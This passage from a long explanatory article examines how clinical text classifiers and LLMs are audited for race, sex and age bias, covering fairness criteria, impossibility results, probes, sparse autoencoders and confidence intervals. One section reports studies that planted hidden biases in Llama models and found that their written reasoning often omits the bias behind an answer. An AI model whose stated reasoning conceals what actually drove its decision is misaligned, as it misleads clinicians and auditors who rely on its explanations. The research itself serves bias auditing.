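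Recall was higher for Medicare patients, but there were also more false alarms, as one would expect when a single threshold is applied to patients who are older and more often ill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women's more complicated combinations of illnesses may make any single disease harder to identify. They did not test whether the links in the model's word predictions caused any of the recall gaps.

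### Trying to train the links away

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove gender from the model by adversarial debiasing. This adds a second, smaller network that tries to guess the patient's gender from the model's internal numbers. Training then adjusts the model to predict hidden words well while making the second network fail. In simplified form, it minimises

error in predicting words − λ × error in guessing gender

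where λ sets how much the second aim counts.

The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9. The number with a significant gap stayed at 20 for false positive rates and at 25 for how often the classifier flagged each sex. The fall from 13 to 9 may be partly chance, since a small change can move a borderline task below the threshold for significance.

The debiased model had not lost the information either. The researchers trained a new classifier on its internal numbers, and the classifier could still recover the protected attributes. Debiasing had only made gender hard for one small network to detect, and training against a network as powerful as BERT would have taken too much computation.

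Removing every trace of gender from the numbers might not have been desirable anyway, because any classifier built on them alone would then have to flag equal shares of men and women, even for diseases that are more common in one sex. The method also requires retraining the model, which a hospital can't do with a commercial LLM.

### Does a model exaggerate its data?

A model might amplify patterns in its training text. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, argues that ClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, does this. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, described the patient in eight ways, such as "Black female", and hid a word about the patient's behaviour. Soetan then compared the probability the model gave that word for each description with its probability for a White man.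 "Requested" and "agreed", for example, were less likely for Black patients of either sex than for White men.

Soetan also checked whether each difference ran in the same direction as in the notes. Of 32 significant differences, 21 (66%) were reversed. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of the bias and amplifies associations beyond what its data support.

The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. Amplification normally means that a model enlarges a difference in the data, but Soetan's measure counts only reversals. "Refused" is about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes (15.4 versus 7.8 per 10,000 tokens), yet ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. The audit classifies this as amplified bias, although the model reversed an unflattering association. If ClinicalBERT had tripled the difference, the audit would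 have classified the result as a reflection of the data.

The count is also weak evidence. If the model's differences were unrelated to those in the notes, about 16 of 32 would run in the opposite direction, and 21 or more would do so about 5.5% of the time. The paper's detailed tables list 17 significant differences, not 32. Sixteen of these can be checked against the paper's word frequencies, and 13 of those 16 run in the opposite direction.

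That is more lopsided, but the frequencies come from very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, and every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, which suggests samples of only about 2,400 and 2,100 tokens, a few pages each. One more or one fewer occurrence of the word being counted would reverse 7 of the 13 results. The paper also gives two contradictory pairs of rates for "compliance", one higher for White patients and the other higher for Black patients.

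A reversal also has a simpler possible explanation. ClinicalBERT's developers built it on an earlier model trained on biomedical papers and general text, so an association that contradicts the hospital notes may come from that earlier training. The audit does show that ClinicalBERT's word predictions depend on how a sentence describes the patient, but its advice that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough rests on the weaker claim about amplification.

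To test that claim properly, a researcher would need to know everything the model learned from. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) provided this kind of documentation for a pretraining collection called HC4. It contains 89 billion tokens from about 36 million documents, nearly all scientific articles and abstracts, with no patient notes. For each source, they list the number of documents, the share of duplicates removed and the contribution to the total. They released only part of the text because some licences forbid redistribution.

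They then trained nine small models, one for each combination of three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three text collections (HC4 and two of general web text). They gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without a description of the patient's group, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to different drugs. Describing the patient as Black tended to raise the probability of painkillers in the models trained on HC4. It tended to lower that probability in the models trained on web text, especially for non-opioid painkillers. Describing the patient as elderly lowered the probability of opioids in the HC4 models and generally raised it in the web-text models.

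The model's design also mattered. Among models trained on one of the web collections, FineWeb, the Llama version made opioids more likely for every ethnic group except Asian patients, while the others tended to make them less likely for several groups. With only one model for each combination, chance in training could explain some of this variation. Maslenkova and colleagues call the increases "overprescription", but they compared each answer with the model's answer to a neutral version of the case, not with the correct treatment. The models also had under 180 million parameters, far fewer than current LLMs. Even so, the results suggest that a developer can't predict the direction of a bias from a list of the training data and has to test each model.

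### Sparse autoencoders

A single number inside an LLM often has no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the LLM's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given word. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from the few active features. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, which people or another LLM can name by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

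Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features but had to relabel the features for medical use. For example, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements.

The researchers ran discharge summaries of Black and White patients through the models and looked for the features that best predicted race. The strongest predictor was a feature that represented African-American identity. It predicted race by itself with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, even though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. Adam and colleagues had already shown that race can be predicted from redacted notes. In the smaller model, the feature responded to "African-American"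 and to conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to "cocaine", "incarceration" and gunshot wounds.

To find out whether the feature affected the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it artificially. They replaced its activity *z* with

*z* + α × *z*_max

where *z*_max is the highest activity of any feature on that text and α sets the strength. They then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed it by −1 and 9 points.

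This shows that the feature can influence the answer, but it probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly because it produced many "yes" answers, and that value may have pushed the feature far above its usual level.

When the models wrote fictional cases of certain conditions, nearly all the patients were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced this more than instructing the models to avoid stereotypes did.

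| Condition | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing features related to race hardly helped in more realistic tasks, such as judging from patients' records whether they were at risk of a condition or should receive pain relief. Even removing all of these features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the racial difference in four of five tests, although in the cocaine test it shifted the model towards "yes" for White patients. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts, in which case removing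 it would also remove some medical information.

It is unclear whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types on artificial data whose true features they knew, and three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. On real models, the features of partly random autoencoders were almost as interpretable as those of fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an experiment in which sparse autoencoders' apparent advantage in classifying text shrank when researchers compared them with a stronger conventional method. An auditor who finds a feature linking Black patients with cocaine has good reason to test the model for that bias, but failing to find one is weak evidence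 that the model hasn't learned the link.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The explanation that an LLM writes with its answer is much easier to read than its internal numbers, but it can omit the influence of race. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature for Black patients, race did not appear in any explanation as a reason for the predicted belligerence. In one example, the reasons given were instead the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

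Some biases are more visible than others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted one of three biases in each of 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then checked how often the written reasoning openly used the bias when the model gave the biased answer.

| Planted bias | Versions | Reasoning used the bias openly |
|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
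| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

Another LLM also investigated the models, with or without tools for examining their internal numbers. Sparse autoencoders and two other tools helped it identify the racial bias but not the age bias. In one run, a tool caused the model under investigation to invent a lithium prescription, and the investigator spent the whole run pursuing that false lead and didn't test age. These biases came from training on answers alone, so biases learned from ordinary text may be easier or harder to spot.

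Written reasoning can be unreliable even when bias isn't involved. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically meaningful details in medical exam questions, for example by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or changing the patient's sex. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the same answer was usually acceptable, since clinicians judged it still defensible in 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed. More troubling, the reasoning often ignored the new detail. Corrupting the reasoning also left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the answers didn't depend much on it.

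Most of these models were small and some were several years old, so newer LLMs may give more faithful explanations. Until a hospital has tested whether its own classifier's explanations are faithful, it shouldn't treat an explanation that omits race as evidence that race didn't affect the classification.

### What a probe proves

An auditor can also train a small model, called a probe, to predict race or sex from a classifier's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is separate from the original model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, an encoder classifier bases its score on *w*·*h*, where *h* is the list of internal numbers and *w* is the list of their weights. If the weights are zero for all the numbers that reveal race, a probe can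 still find race even though those numbers don't affect the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the information may be left over from an earlier stage of processing.

A stronger test removes the information and checks whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much the property mattered for the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They also removed the same amount of information at random, to rule out general damage as the cause of any change. But removal can leave traces that the model still uses, or damage related information, as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains. If removing race also weakens the model's representation of sickle cell disease, a change in the output doesn't prove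 that the model relied on race.

Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a removal test in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*. They trained a neural network on 3.5 million pathology reports from six American cancer registries to represent each report as 400 numbers. One model used these numbers to identify which of 70 sites in the body the cancer came from, and another used them to predict the patient's race.

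Twelve numbers were among the 50 most important for both models. Together they accounted for 40% of the total importance in the site model but only 6% in the race model. Removing them and retraining the site model reduced its accuracy by 0.07%. Shivanna and colleagues conclude that the numbers can be used to classify cancers "without significant demographic bias influencing the outcomes".

Yet the reported recall gap between racial groups still averages about 0.52, and removing the shared numbers changed the gaps by at most 0.007. These results are compatible, because a recall gap can arise even when the classifier has no information about race. If a laboratory that mostly serves one community words its reports unusually, the classifier may miss cancers in that community even if its internal numbers contain no information about who the patients are.

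The removal test was also limited because it removed only 12 of the 400 numbers, and Shivanna and colleagues believe that information about race is spread across many of them. If they are right, most of that information remained. The overlap of 12 isn't especially small, since two random lists of 50 would share about 6 (50 × 50 / 400). The race model was also a weak probe. It was right 84% of the time, but 84.2% of the reports came from White patients, so labelling every patient White would have done as well. Its failure to recognise most patients from minority groups doesn't show that the numbers contain no information about their race.

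The figure of 0.52 needs equal caution, because the average gives a rare cancer as much weight as breast cancer and some racial groups were very small. Patients whose race was recorded as "other" had only about 1,100 reports, or 16 per site on average, and a rare cancer may have had only one or two.

Suppose the classifier's true recall for a rare cancer is 0.80 in every group. Most groups have plenty of cases, but two have only one patient each. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, chance alone produces these results:

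| The two patients' cancers | Probability | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both found | 64% | 0.20 |
| One found, one missed | 32% | 1.00 |
| Both missed | 4% | 0.80 |

The average gap is 0.48, although the classifier works equally well for everyone. With two patients in each small group, it would still be 0.39. Much of the reported gap could therefore be noise, but a real difference could be hidden in it.

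The average gap in false positive rates was only 0.002, but this isn't very reassuring. With 70 possible sites, nearly every report is a non-case for any given site, so false positive rates are tiny for all groups.

To learn whether it misses more cancers in some groups, a registry would have to report recall and case counts for each cancer within each group. It could start with common cancers, for which even fairly small groups may have enough cases to measure recall.

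## Comparing error rates between patient groups

The standard audit of a classifier scores it separately for each patient group. It needs no access to the model's internal numbers, so a hospital can run it on a commercial LLM. The auditor runs the classifier on notes with reliable labels, sorts the results by group and counts each group's errors. (If the labels miss more cases in one group, as billing codes can, the audit may miss the gap too.)

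Many researchers don't compare error rates between patient groups. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any measure of fairness. Researchers who do compare groups use different measures, which matters because a classifier can pass one test of fairness and fail another. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) found 12 studies that had looked for racial bias, nine of which used only one measure each. The most common measure, the difference in recall or in the share of cases missed, appeared in only five studies.

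### Five fairness criteria

For each group, let TP be the number of true cases the classifier flags, FN the number of true cases it misses, FP the number of non-cases it flags and TN the number of non-cases it does not flag. Each criterion uses a different figure, which must be the same in every group.

| Criterion | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
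| Equal opportunity | Recall: TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalized odds | Recall and the false positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal PPV (predictive parity) | PPV: TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration | Share of true cases among patients with the same score |

A score can be calibrated in both groups and still produce unequal PPVs, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of patients who score 0.9 and 60% of those who score 0.6 are true cases. If most flagged patients score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, PPV will be higher in the first group.

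Demographic parity doesn't depend on which patients are true cases, so a program that flagged a random tenth of each group would satisfy it. In the cancer site model of Shivanna and colleagues, the share of reports assigned to a site differed between racial groups by only 0.019 on average, even though the measured gap in recall was large. With 70 possible sites, the average site receives 1.4% of reports, so the shares could differ only slightly.

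The right criterion depends on what happens to the flagged patients. In screening for social needs, a missed patient gets no call, so equal opportunity is usually the best fit. It doesn't measure false alarms, so a hospital should also check PPV to see how many calls its staff will waste. In triage, rating a patient too low delays treatment and rating one too high takes a bed from someone else, so equalized odds is more suitable.

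Chen and colleagues describe a standard of equal allocation for scarce services, under which a model would distribute kidney transplants proportionally among patient groups. This is close to demographic parity. It makes sense if the groups have similar needs, or if nobody trusts the records of those needs. But if homelessness is three times as common in one group, equal shares of a housing programme would turn away more homeless people from that group. Calibration is then a better standard, because patients with the same score have the same chance of being in need, whatever their group. But calibration only helps if the score predicts need itself, unlike the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

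In research, a team that recruits patients for a trial needs similar PPVs, or one group's sample will contain more people without the disease. A team that compares how common a disease is needs equalized odds, and even then it has to correct the results. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, then

share flagged = recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

If a model has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, a group in which 30% of patients have the disease will appear to have a rate of 31%, and a group in which 10% have it will appear to have a rate of 17%. The apparent difference between the groups is 14 percentage points, although the true difference is 20. If the recall and false positive rate are the same in both groups, researchers can use one pair of values to calculate each group's true rate from its apparent rate. Otherwise they need a separate pair for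 each group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a classifier screens 3,000 patients in each of two groups for insecure housing. The problem affects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. The classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.60 in both.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 900 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 720 | 240 |
| Non-cases | 2,100 | 2,700 |
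| Non-cases flagged | 480 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 23% | 6% |

Patients with secure housing are almost four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The classifier therefore violates equalized odds, although it satisfies equal opportunity and equal PPV. Equalizing the false positive rates would require changing the sensitivity or PPV.

The reason is arithmetic. In a group of *N* patients, the classifier correctly flags recall × *p* × *N* of them. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of non-cases, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the equation that Chouldechova derived:

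false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × recall

If recall and PPV are equal in two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier raises no false alarms or finds no true cases. Equalising the false positive rates instead would make PPV differ. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, PPV would be 0.77 in the first group and 0.47 in the second.

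The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a program with equal PPVs could not have had equal error rates.

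Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They required calibration, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. Let *a* be the average score of true cases and *b* that of non-cases. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its share of true cases, so

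*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

which rearranges to

*b* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold in both only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the model never errs. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the model never errs or the medical condition is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can approximately hold only if one of these two exceptions approximately holds. The result applies equally to scores that people assign.

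The same conflict appears in classifiers of clinical text. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, built a neural network that screens the first 24 hours of a patient's hospital notes for misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs. The labels came from interviews with patients at a Chicago hospital, so they didn't depend on what the notes contained. The network missed 18% to 19% of cases and wrongly flagged 3% of non-cases among both Black and White patients, which nearly satisfies equalized odds. But 29% of the flags were wrong in one group and 22% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the interviews identified misuse more often in one group, although the rounded 3% figure could hide a small difference in false positive rates.

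The best detector of stigmatizing language that Xue and colleagues tested had a higher false positive rate for gender-expansive patients than for others (26% against 10%), which makes it look biased against them. But its flags were also more likely to be right for gender-expansive patients (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.83 against 0.74), because far more of their notes contained such language. If the detector's false positive rate for these patients fell to 10% and its recall stayed the same, their PPV would rise to about 0.93, doubling the gap in PPV.

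A vendor could misuse these theorems to excuse any gap. The equation gives the difference in false positive rates that unequal rates of a condition can explain, which is often small. If recall is 0.80 and PPV is 0.60 in both groups, and 12% of one group and 10% of the other have the condition, the false positive rates are 7.3% and 5.9%. If the measured false positive rates were 15% and 6%, the difference in how common the condition is would not account for the gap. The equation also does not require recall to differ between the groups.

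### Judging decisions by benefit and harm

One reply to the impossibility results is that a classifier should be judged by how much its decisions help or harm patients, rather than by whether its error rates are equal. Suppose that finding a patient without secure housing does 10 units of good, and that each unnecessary call does staff 1 unit of harm. In the example with 3,000 patients per group, the classifier produces a net benefit of 6,720 units in the first group and 2,240 in the second. In both groups, that is about 7.5 units per patient in need. By this standard the two groups fare equally well, even though their false positive rates are 23% and 6%.

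Which gap is more serious depends on whether a false alarm harms the patient or wastes staff time. A mistaken note about drug misuse can affect a patient for years, and 23% of the first group's non-cases would face that harm, compared with 6% of the second group's. An auditor therefore has to establish who each kind of error harms before comparing the gaps.

The same reasoning can set the threshold. If *B* is the benefit of flagging a true case and *C* the harm of flagging a non-case, flagging helps on average when the probability of a true case exceeds

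*C* / (*B* + *C*)

A threshold of 2%, for example, implies that finding a case is worth 49 times the harm of a false alarm.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. The calculator uses a few yes-or-no facts rather than text. If the risk is at least 2%, it recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race as an input. A later version replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

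The change reduced the recall gap between Black children and others from 0.44 to 0.14. It also altered many recommendations among the 292 children in the test:

| | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

The researchers then modelled what would follow from each recommendation, including the urine test, antibiotics, possible resistance and a return visit. They assigned each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and calculated the average, weighted by probability. The average utility was 0.950 for both versions of the calculator. The difference in average utility between the racial groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily make patients' outcomes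 fairer.

The general point is sound, but this study is weak evidence that the recall gap did children no harm. The utilities were based only on medical bills, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, about $24 for the catheter and $4 for antibiotics. They excluded a child's pain and kidney damage from an untreated infection. The researchers also adjusted the utilities until the model was indifferent at a risk of exactly 2%, so the calculator's existing threshold helped determine the utilities used to evaluate it.

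The analysis also took the probability of infection from the calculator, so if the first version underestimated the risk for Black children, the analysis would underestimate the harm of not testing them. Recalibrating the predictions barely changed the average utility, but the sample was small, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the two versions are equally good for each group.

Equal utility is also a questionable target. A group with fewer infections will have better outcomes on average with any calculator or without one. It may be more useful to measure how much a tool improves each group's outcomes over the care patients would otherwise receive.

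### How large a gap chance can produce

Recall depends only on true cases, so a test set with thousands of notes may still give a very rough estimate for a small group. If recall is *r* on *n* true cases, its 95% confidence interval is roughly

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

A recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if *n* is 50 and about 3.5 points if *n* is 500.

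The gap between two groups' error rates is more uncertain than either group's error rate alone, and most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If recall is 0.90 on 500 cases in one group and 0.80 on 50 cases in another, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the classifier may work equally well for both. Adding more patients from the larger group would barely reduce that margin. If recall is around 0.80, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 490 true cases in each group. If 2% of notes describe a true case, finding that many requires labelling about 25,000 randomly chosen notes per group.

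Auditors often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set until the new sample is as large as the original. Return each patient to the pool after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate recall for each group in this sample, and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
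4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the gaps. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Samples should be drawn by patient rather than by note, because ten notes about one patient tend to repeat the same phrases and so provide less information than ten notes about ten patients. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) used bootstrapped confidence intervals to compare how often a classifier of clinical notes missed opioid misuse in different racial groups. The classifier missed a larger share of cases among Black patients than among White patients, according to the 2022 review by Huang and colleagues.

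The bootstrap fails in very small groups. If a classifier finds all eight true cases in a group, every resample will also have a recall of 100%, so the interval will have no width. An exact calculation gives an interval of 63% to 100%. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a 2026 study of LLMs that classify symptoms, had one test set with only one Asian and two Black patients, which is too few for any statistical method to give a useful comparison.

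Testing for gaps between many groups makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant gap even if the classifier's error rates are the same in every group (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to reach 0.25%, but this also makes real gaps harder to detect. It is better to choose a few important comparisons before looking at the results and to treat any other gaps as hypotheses to test on new patients.

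The number of comparisons grows quickly when auditors combine traits. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups. If a test set contains 500 true cases, each group has an average of 12.5, and a recall of 0.80 in a group that size has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. But auditors who check only one trait at a time can miss the groups with the worst results.

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, trained a model on notes, vital signs and other data from MIMIC-III to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The model's AUPRC, which is roughly its average PPV across all levels of recall, was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

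Some of this gap reflects the measure. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who died, which was 9% for Black patients and 13% overall. On AUC, which doesn't depend on the death rate in this way, the difference was much smaller (0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall). In a bootstrap test, the model still worked significantly better for White patients than for Black patients. The difference between Hispanic and White patients was not significant, even though Hispanic patients, who made up only 3% of the data, had the highest AUPRC of any group (0.77).

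An auditor who can't measure every combination can start with the groups most likely to be harmed, pool several years of notes, and report the number of true cases beside each figure. Leaving an entry blank and marking it "too few cases" is less misleading than reporting a recall based on four patients.

### How thresholds change the gaps

A classifier doesn't have one recall gap. It has a different gap at every threshold, as in this invented example:

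| Threshold | Recall, first group | Recall, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flag everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Above 1 (flag no one) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tested this model at a threshold of 0.3 would report a gap of 5 points, but a hospital that used it at 0.5 would have a gap of 20. The audit therefore has to use the same threshold that the hospital will use or, for a prompted classifier, the same exact prompt.

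Choosing a threshold for overall accuracy can widen the gap in error rates between patient groups. When Xue and colleagues picked thresholds that maximised BERT's accuracy on the training notes, the model classified 121 of the 151 test notes correctly, up from 117. The recall gap between gender-expansive patients and others grew from 17 points to 31, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 43 to 45. Thresholds chosen for fairness narrowed the gaps but lowered BERT's accuracy. Xue and colleagues prioritised false positive rates because they wanted a tool for auditing documentation, where uneven false alarms would bring more scrutiny to notes about some patients than others.

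A drawback of setting a separate threshold for each group is that a patient with a score of 0.6 may get a social worker's call if she belongs to one group but not if she belongs to the other. If the scores are calibrated, patients with that score are equally likely to need the call in both groups.

### When a useless model scores as fair

At the thresholds in the first and last rows of the table, the program gives everyone the same answer, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. An audit that measures only gaps between groups will therefore rate it highly.

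*Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, a 2026 study of models that predict patients' health risks without using text, tested a model in Virginia that had been trained on another population. Among 53 Native American patients, the model had a high recall of 0.87 but also a false positive rate of 0.92, which corresponds to flagging 13 of 15 true cases and 35 of 38 non-cases. Two other models had a recall of 0.20, or 3 of the 15 true cases.

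Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025), in *mFARM*, found the same problem in LLMs. They used hospital records from MIMIC-IV to create two yes-or-no tasks: whether an emergency patient needs immediate care, and whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers. Each case had one version without the patient's race or gender and 12 versions that added them. Five measures compare the probabilities that a model gives to these versions:

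- whether a group's average moves up or down
- how far its answers move from the neutral version
- whether its answers are more spread out
- whether the whole distribution has a different shape
- whether the changes grow as the model's probability for the neutral version rises

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no detected unfairness, and their geometric mean is the mFARM score.

On the emergency task, BioLlama, a small medical LLM, had an mFARM fairness score of 0.847 and an accuracy of 49.2%. The cases were split evenly between the two answers, so random guessing would have been about as accurate. Before fine-tuning, the models often gave nearly every patient the same answer. Fine-tuning on the task raised BioLlama's accuracy to 73.8% and its fairness score to 0.883.

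To stop useless models from ranking highly, Adappanavar and colleagues combine the two figures in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

Combining accuracy and fairness into one score only partly solves the problem. On the same task, Mistral had an accuracy of 51.3% and a fairness score of 0.916, for a combined score of 0.658. Qwen had an accuracy of 63.2% and a fairness score of 0.690, for a combined score of 0.660. The combined scores are nearly equal, even though Mistral was barely better than chance and Qwen was 11.9 percentage points more accurate. A safer rule is to require a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate in every group before comparing the gaps between groups.

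Another weakness of the mFARM score is that a model receives a perfect 1.0 on any measure where a statistical test finds no significant difference. Small test sets make differences harder to detect, so they can make a model look fairer. The opioid task had 273 test cases and the emergency task had 1,020, so scores on the two tasks are difficult to compare.

When the emergency prompt contained only the patient's complaint and age, Qwen's fairness score fell from 0.690 to 0 and Mistral's from 0.916 to 0.286. A hospital that audits a classifier on complete records may therefore underestimate how biased the classifier is on the brief notes available when a patient first arrives.

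### Building fairness into training

Developers can also try to prevent gaps during training by adding a penalty for them. In simplified form, the model minimises

prediction error + λ × (recall gap + gap in false positive rates)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A model can reduce the penalty by improving its results for the group it serves worst. It can also do so by getting worse for the other group, or by giving everyone nearly the same answer.

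The evidence on methods for reducing bias is mixed. In two studies reviewed by Huang and colleagues, changing the training process was ineffective at reducing racial bias and did worse than other methods. One of those other methods, reweighting, gives some patients more weight in the training data. In a model that predicted postpartum depression, it raised the ratio between two racial groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.31 to 0.79, where 1 is parity. But for models that did not classify text, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* reports that reweighting did not improve equalized odds. Two changes to the training process, adversarial training and reinforcement learning, did improve it.

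All eight studies in the review that tried to reduce bias reported success on the measure they had chosen. Since the criteria conflict, success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. A fairer comparison would include recall, the false positive rate and PPV for each group before and after the change.

In a study published in February 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues tested a fairness penalty on language models that predicted patients' race from clinical notes. Such predictions could help auditors when race is missing from the record. UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary by the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works, describes the comparison. Several transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, processed the text as one continuous sequence. A hierarchical convolutional neural network followed the structure of the record, which groups sentences into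 notes and notes into visits. The hierarchical network was both more accurate and fairer than the transformers.

The researchers then added a penalty based on equalized odds. According to *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a Springer Nature Communities post by one of the researchers, the penalty substantially narrowed the racial gaps in some transformers, especially those that started with severe gaps. In other models, it reduced overall performance or made behaviour unstable. Even where the main gaps narrowed, differences remained between groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age.

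It is unclear why the hierarchical network did better. The researchers attribute the result to its structure, which matches that of clinical records. It may also have used more of each patient's record, since many encoders have short input limits.

The results may not carry over to a classifier of housing problems or cancers. In this study the label was race itself, so recall for Black patients was the share of Black patients whom the model identified as Black, and equalising recall between races meant identifying each race equally well. In most clinical classifiers the label is something other than the patient's group, so a penalty could behave differently.

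Abulibdeh and colleagues found that unequal group sizes alone did not explain the gaps, which also varied with how clinicians documented their patients. A training penalty can't supply information that the notes lack. Suppose staff leave a fifth of the housing problems in one group out of the notes but record all of them in the other. A classifier that flags only patients whose notes contain evidence of a problem can reach a recall of at most 80% in the first group. If it finds 95% of cases in the second, training can close the gap only by making it miss more of those cases or flag patients in the first group whose notes contain no sign of a problem.

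## Counterfactual tests: changing only the patient's description

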